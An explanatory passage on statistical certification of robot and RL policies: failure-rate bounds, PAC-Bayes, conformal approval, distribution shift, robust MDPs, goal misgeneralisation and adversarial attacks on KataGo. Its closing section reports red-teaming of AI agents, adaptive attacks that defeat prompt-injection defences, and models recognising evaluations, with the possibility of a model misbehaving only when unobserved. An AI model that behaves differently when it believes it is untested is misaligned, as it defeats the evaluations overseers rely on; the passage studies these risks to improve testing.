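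After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so certifying a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. At one minute per trial, a single robot would need 5.7 years. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the engineer retrains the policy, even slightly, the old trials no longer count because they tested a different policy. The rule also treats all failures alike, whether the robot drops a cup or injures someone.

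### Choosing a policy by its test results

The rule of three assumes that the engineer chose the policy before seeing the results. Suppose that 1,000 versions of a policy each fail 2% of the time, and the engineer runs 300 trials on each. The chance that any one version passes all 300 trials is 0.98^300, or 0.23%, so on average about two of them will. If the engineer picks one of these, the rule appears to show that it fails less than 1% of the time, although its true failure rate is 2%.

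The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy again on fresh trials. The engineer can also account for the selection by dividing the permitted 5% error among the 1,000 candidates. This raises the limit to log(20,000)/n, or 9.9/n, so reaching the original limit takes about 3.3 times as many trials.

Training also selects a policy, so if the engineer uses the training episodes as the test, the candidates are all the policies the network can represent. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the limit after n episodes becomes about 11 billion/n, which is vacuous for any realistic n.

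### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting every possible network. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a probability distribution over the network's parameters, called the prior. Training produces another distribution, the posterior, and the bound applies to a policy drawn at random from it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory*, give the standard form for N training tasks. With probability at least 1−δ,

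average loss on new tasks ≤ average loss on training tasks + √((KL + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

where losses lie between 0 and 1, and KL is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. The bound is therefore tight if training changed the distribution only a little.

For example, let both distributions add random noise of the same size to each of a million parameters. If training shifts every parameter by a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation, the KL divergence is 50. With 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.17, so a policy that fails on 5% of training tasks fails on at most 22% of new ones. If training shifts every parameter by a tenth of the standard deviation, the divergence is 5,000 and the bound is vacuous. More noise would reduce the divergence, but the policy would then have to work with that noise in its parameters.

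Reinforcement learning adds the difficulty that the steps within an episode depend on each other. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* handles this with a mixing time τ, which measures how many steps the process takes to forget where it started. For long episodes, its guarantee is approximately

average return ≥ measured return − r × √(τ × (KL + log(√2/δ)) / (T(1−γ²)))

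where T is the number of episodes and r is the largest reward. The number of episodes required grows as 1/(1−γ), compared with 1/(1−γ)⁴ for an earlier bound. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 100 million.

The paper's experiments computed the bound from 100 episodes of 500 steps, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. If r is 1 and the KL divergence is 10, the guarantee subtracts 2.5 from the measured return when τ = 1. It subtracts 25 when τ = 100 and 80 when τ = 1,000. The largest possible return is about 100, so the bound can go from informative to nearly useless as τ grows.

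The experiments covered four simulated robots, each controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The algorithm recalculated the bound every 20,000 steps and used it to guide training. For one robot, the bound became informative within the first 100,000 of a million steps. The robots performed about as well as those trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that the method builds on.

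These certificates are less secure than the theorem because the algorithm estimates τ from how quickly correlations between rewards fade. If the estimate is too low, the certificate is too optimistic. In the earlier task with two irreversible doors, τ would be infinite, since the agent's first choice determines all its later rewards. The method also reweights old episodes to evaluate new policies. Capping large weights makes the resulting estimate more conservative when returns are positive. But the code normalises the weights, which can raise small ones, so the paper's argument that the estimate is conservative doesn't cover it.

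### Statistical certificates for robots

A simpler approach is to keep testing and retraining until a policy passes. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) train a policy on a set of simulated scenarios and then test it on new random ones. If it fails, they add the failures to the training set and start again. A policy passes only if it has no failures in well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios. This certifies with 99% confidence that the policy breaks a safety rule, or earns less than a stated reward, in at most 1% of scenarios.

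Repeated attempts are another form of selection, because each one gives a bad policy a chance to pass by luck. But a policy that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.004% chance of passing all 1,000 trials, so the total risk would stay below 1% even after 200 attempts.

Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 publicly available policies for simulated walking and hopping robots, trained with standard algorithms. Nineteen failed the safety check. The new method's policy for a simulated humanoid passed with a certified reward of 12,240, higher than the average reward of every method in the comparison. The researchers say this humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, but the certificate allows falls in up to 1% of scenarios.

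Training the humanoid's policy took almost 17 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, equivalent to about 11,000 hours on one core. The standard methods took between 5 and 20 hours on one graphics card. Most of the extra computation probably comes from the training method, which tries random changes to the parameters instead of calculating gradients. An engineer could run the same final test on a policy trained by any other method.

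*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) extends the method by gradually enlarging the set of starting states, beginning with a region that a Lyapunov function certifies for a simplified model. The final tested regions were larger than the starting ones by a factor of 6 for a pole balanced on a cart and 224 for a quadrotor. Since the cart's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has 12, both regions are only about 57% wider in each dimension. Four versions of SAC broke the safety limits in 7% to 54% of scenarios in these larger regions.

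### Deciding which policies to approve

A factory that trains many policies needs a rule for deciding which ones to use. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) developed such a rule in *DEPLOY-RL* for simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. They call a policy unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios from a "deployment contract", a stated mix of normal and stressful conditions. A second network predicts a policy's risk from its test results, as a number between 0 and 1. Because this network can be wrong, they correct its predictions with conformal prediction.

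1. They take 500 other policies and use fresh simulations to label each one safe or unsafe.
2. For each unsafe policy, they record the error as 1 minus the predicted risk. For each safe policy, they record 0.
3. They find the number q that about 90% of these errors don't exceed.
4. They approve a new policy only if its predicted risk plus q is at most 0.05.

If the rule approved an unsafe policy, the error for that policy would be at least 0.95 + q. If the new policy comes from the same source as the 500, its error exceeds q at most about 10% of the time, so the probability that it is both unsafe and approved is at most about 10%, however poor the second network is.

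This limit is a share of all the policies the factory considers, including those it rejects. If the rule approved only 20% of them, half of the approved policies could be unsafe without breaking the limit. If fewer than 10% of the policies considered were unsafe, approving all of them would also satisfy the limit.

The measured results were better than the guarantee. Of the approved policies, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The rule was conclusive for 88.6% of policies, and a conventional controller took over in the remaining cases. The method used 152 simulations per policy, compared with 185 to 320 for other testing methods, because it concentrated on scenarios near the border between success and failure. These scenarios are unusually difficult, so Jang and colleagues kept them separate from the ones used for the labels.

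The 500 policies came from 18 training configurations with different random seeds. The guarantee covers another policy produced in the same way, but not one from a different algorithm or one that an engineer picked because it looked promising.

### When conditions change after testing

If the distribution of situations changes after testing, the failure rate can grow by the largest ratio between new and old probabilities:

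new failure rate ≤ old failure rate × largest value of (new probability / old probability)

Suppose 3,000 trials without a failure have shown that a delivery robot fails less than 0.1% of the time. It snowed in 1% of the trials, but the robot will work in a city where it snows 20% of the time. The largest ratio between how often a condition occurs in the city and how often it occurred in the trials is therefore 20, which raises the limit on the failure rate to 2%. In the worst case, all the failures happen in snow, where the robot could fail up to 10% of the time without exceeding the original limit. If there was no snow in the trials, the ratio is infinite and the tests give no limit.

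Small changes multiply over an episode, as in importance sampling. If each transition is up to 1% more likely, the ratio over 500 steps can reach 145, which raises the limit from 0.1% to 14%.

In experiments by Jang and colleagues, a 10% shift in conditions raised the share of approved policies that were unsafe from 4.4% to 7.2%, and a 30% shift raised it to 19.4%. Recalibrating on recent data lowered the last figure to 9.2%, but this requires someone to notice the change and collect new labels.

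Moving a robot from simulation to the real world is also a distribution shift. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo's final policies worked on a real cart and a real quadrotor, even in the wind from a powerful fan. Earlier versions, which had passed the same statistical test on smaller regions, transferred less well. One failed to balance the pole, and two failed to complete a quadrotor course in a more detailed simulator. Their certificates were valid for the original simulator but did not measure how closely it matched other environments.

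### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how much a policy's return can change when the environment differs slightly from a model. Kearns and Singh introduced it for their exploration algorithm, E3. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 as

difference in return ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward, and ε_T is the largest L1 error in the transitions. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and modelled probabilities of each next state. An L1 error of 0.01 means that the model assigns 0.5% of the probability to the wrong next states.

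If the rewards are exact, γ is 0.99 and ε_T is 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. The largest possible return is 100, so a policy's estimated return could be off by almost half the maximum, even in a simulator that is 99.5% accurate at every step.

This figure is somewhat too high because the usual proof adds a fresh error of 0.5% at each step. After 400 steps, the errors add up to 200% of the probability, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap. At least 99.5% of the overlap survives each step, so at least 13% remains after 400 steps. This gives the exact worst case,

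1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

which is 33.1 in the example. It occurs when a robot earns 1 per step in the simulator, but in the real world has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state where it earns nothing forever. A robot that can recover from small errors may lose far less.

A policy trained in the simulator may also fall short of the best policy, because the simulator may overestimate the trained policy's value and underestimate the best policy's. Lobel and Parr show that this shortfall is at most twice the error for a single policy, or 66 in the example.

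The lemma also has a version that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator, as in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023). Errors in states and actions the policy never visits there don't affect this average. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that the dependence on the horizon can't be improved, so better guarantees have to come from changing how people train simulators.

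L1 error is a poor measure for images. If a simulator predicts a camera image perfectly except for one pixel, it assigns zero probability to the image that occurs. The L1 error is then 2, the largest possible value, and the bound is 99 out of 100. A useful guarantee would need a distance measure that is small for similar images, and an assumption that the policy and its future rewards change little between them.

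### Robust MDPs

Instead of measuring the damage afterwards, an engineer can plan for a range of possible environments. A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution with an uncertainty set, which contains every distribution the engineer considers possible. The agent then maximises its return in the worst case. Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed the basic theory in 2005. The Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

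V(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of [r(s, a) + γ × the smallest expected V(s′) over the distributions in the set for s and a]

Repeated sweeps over a table still converge, as they do for the ordinary equation.

For instance, suppose the corridor robot's moves may fail up to 10% of the time, sending it in the opposite direction. The best policy is still "always go right", but its guaranteed return from cell 2 falls from 0.81 to 0.70. If moves may fail up to half the time, the guaranteed return falls to 0.24, the same as for a robot that chooses each move by tossing a coin. Each guarantee holds for any failure rate up to its limit, even one that changes from step to step.

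Learning a robust policy from a simulator need not take more samples than ordinary learning. In 2023 Laixi Shi and colleagues studied sets in which up to a share σ of the probability can move to other states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is

SA / ((1−γ)² × max(1−γ, σ) × ε²)

For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, this is a tenth of the number of samples needed for an ordinary MDP. Because worst-case transitions can move the agent towards bad states at every step, the values of different states are closer together and easier to estimate. But for sets based on the chi-squared divergence, robust learning can take more samples than an ordinary MDP. Both sample requirements grow with the number of states, so neither is practical when the states are images or text.

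The guarantee also requires the uncertainty set to contain the real environment. But if the set is too large, the agent gives up reward to protect against things that will never happen. The basic theory makes this worse by assuming the worst distribution separately for every state and action, when in reality one quantity, such as the friction of the floor, may determine them all. Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013 that finding the best robust policy is NP-hard if the set can link states in arbitrary ways.

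Engineers who train large networks usually use domain randomisation instead, which varies the simulator at random, for example by changing masses and friction. It improves average performance over the variations rather than the worst case, so it carries no such guarantee. All the SAC policies that failed in the quadrotor and cart tests had trained with it.

### Unseen levels and the CoinRun agent

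Researchers measure generalisation with the Procgen games by training an agent on a fixed number of levels and testing it on new ones from the same generator. Karl Cobbe and colleagues reported in 2019 that agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels in some games. In an earlier study of one game, CoinRun, they still saw some overfitting with 16,000 levels. Scores on training levels can therefore be misleading, but tests on new levels give a valid bound because the generator draws them independently from one distribution.

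Even a perfect score on new levels doesn't show which goal an agent has learned. In the game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, normally at the far right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which earned the same reward as reaching the coin on every training level. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

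No number of tests with the coin at the far right could have exposed the problem. Levels with the coin elsewhere had zero probability in training, so the ratio in the shift bound is infinite. If 2% of test levels had a randomly placed coin, the ratio would be at most 50, and 3,000 trials without a failure would guarantee a failure rate below 5% when every coin is placed at random. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in a small share of training levels made the failure much less common. Either change requires someone to think of moving the coin, which is harder when nobody knows which other goals fit the training rewards.

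### Adversaries that beat Go programs

An opponent can look for situations where a policy fails. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human when it searches ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to beat a frozen copy of it. The first one got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search.

The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented this mistake without making it noticeably weaker. A newly trained adversary exploited a different weakness by letting KataGo build a group of stones in a ring and then capturing the whole group.

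| KataGo's search per move | Win rate of the second adversary |
|---|---|
| None, with the added rule | 100% |
| 4,096 positions, with the added rule | 95.7% |
| 10 million positions, without the rule | 72% |

These adversaries don't play Go well in general, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs beat them easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the ring strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without computer help during play.

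In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo. After KataGo's developers had trained it on examples of the attack, a new adversary won 91% of games. The researchers then alternated between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them, but a new attacker still won 81%. When they replaced KataGo's usual network architecture with a vision transformer, an attacker still won 78%. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring strategy. The defences stopped the attacks they were built for, but an attacker could always train against the finished defence.

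The rule of three doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the trials and later use come from one fixed distribution. A million games without a failure against ordinary opponents would put an upper bound on the failure rate against such opponents, but an adversary can choose to play only the rare games in which KataGo fails.

### Language-model agents

Attackers can also adapt to language models. In a 2025 competition run by Andy Zou and colleagues, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. A low failure rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

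Later that year, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. As with KataGo, the original tests were accurate for the attacks they included.

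Another problem arises if the model can recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could often tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but one that misbehaves only when it is confident it isn't being tested could pass any number of recognisable tests.

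Testers can reduce this risk by replaying requests from real users, so that the tests start from the same distribution as actual use. For an agent that sends emails or changes files, testers also have to simulate the result of each action, and an unrealistic result at any step could reveal the test.
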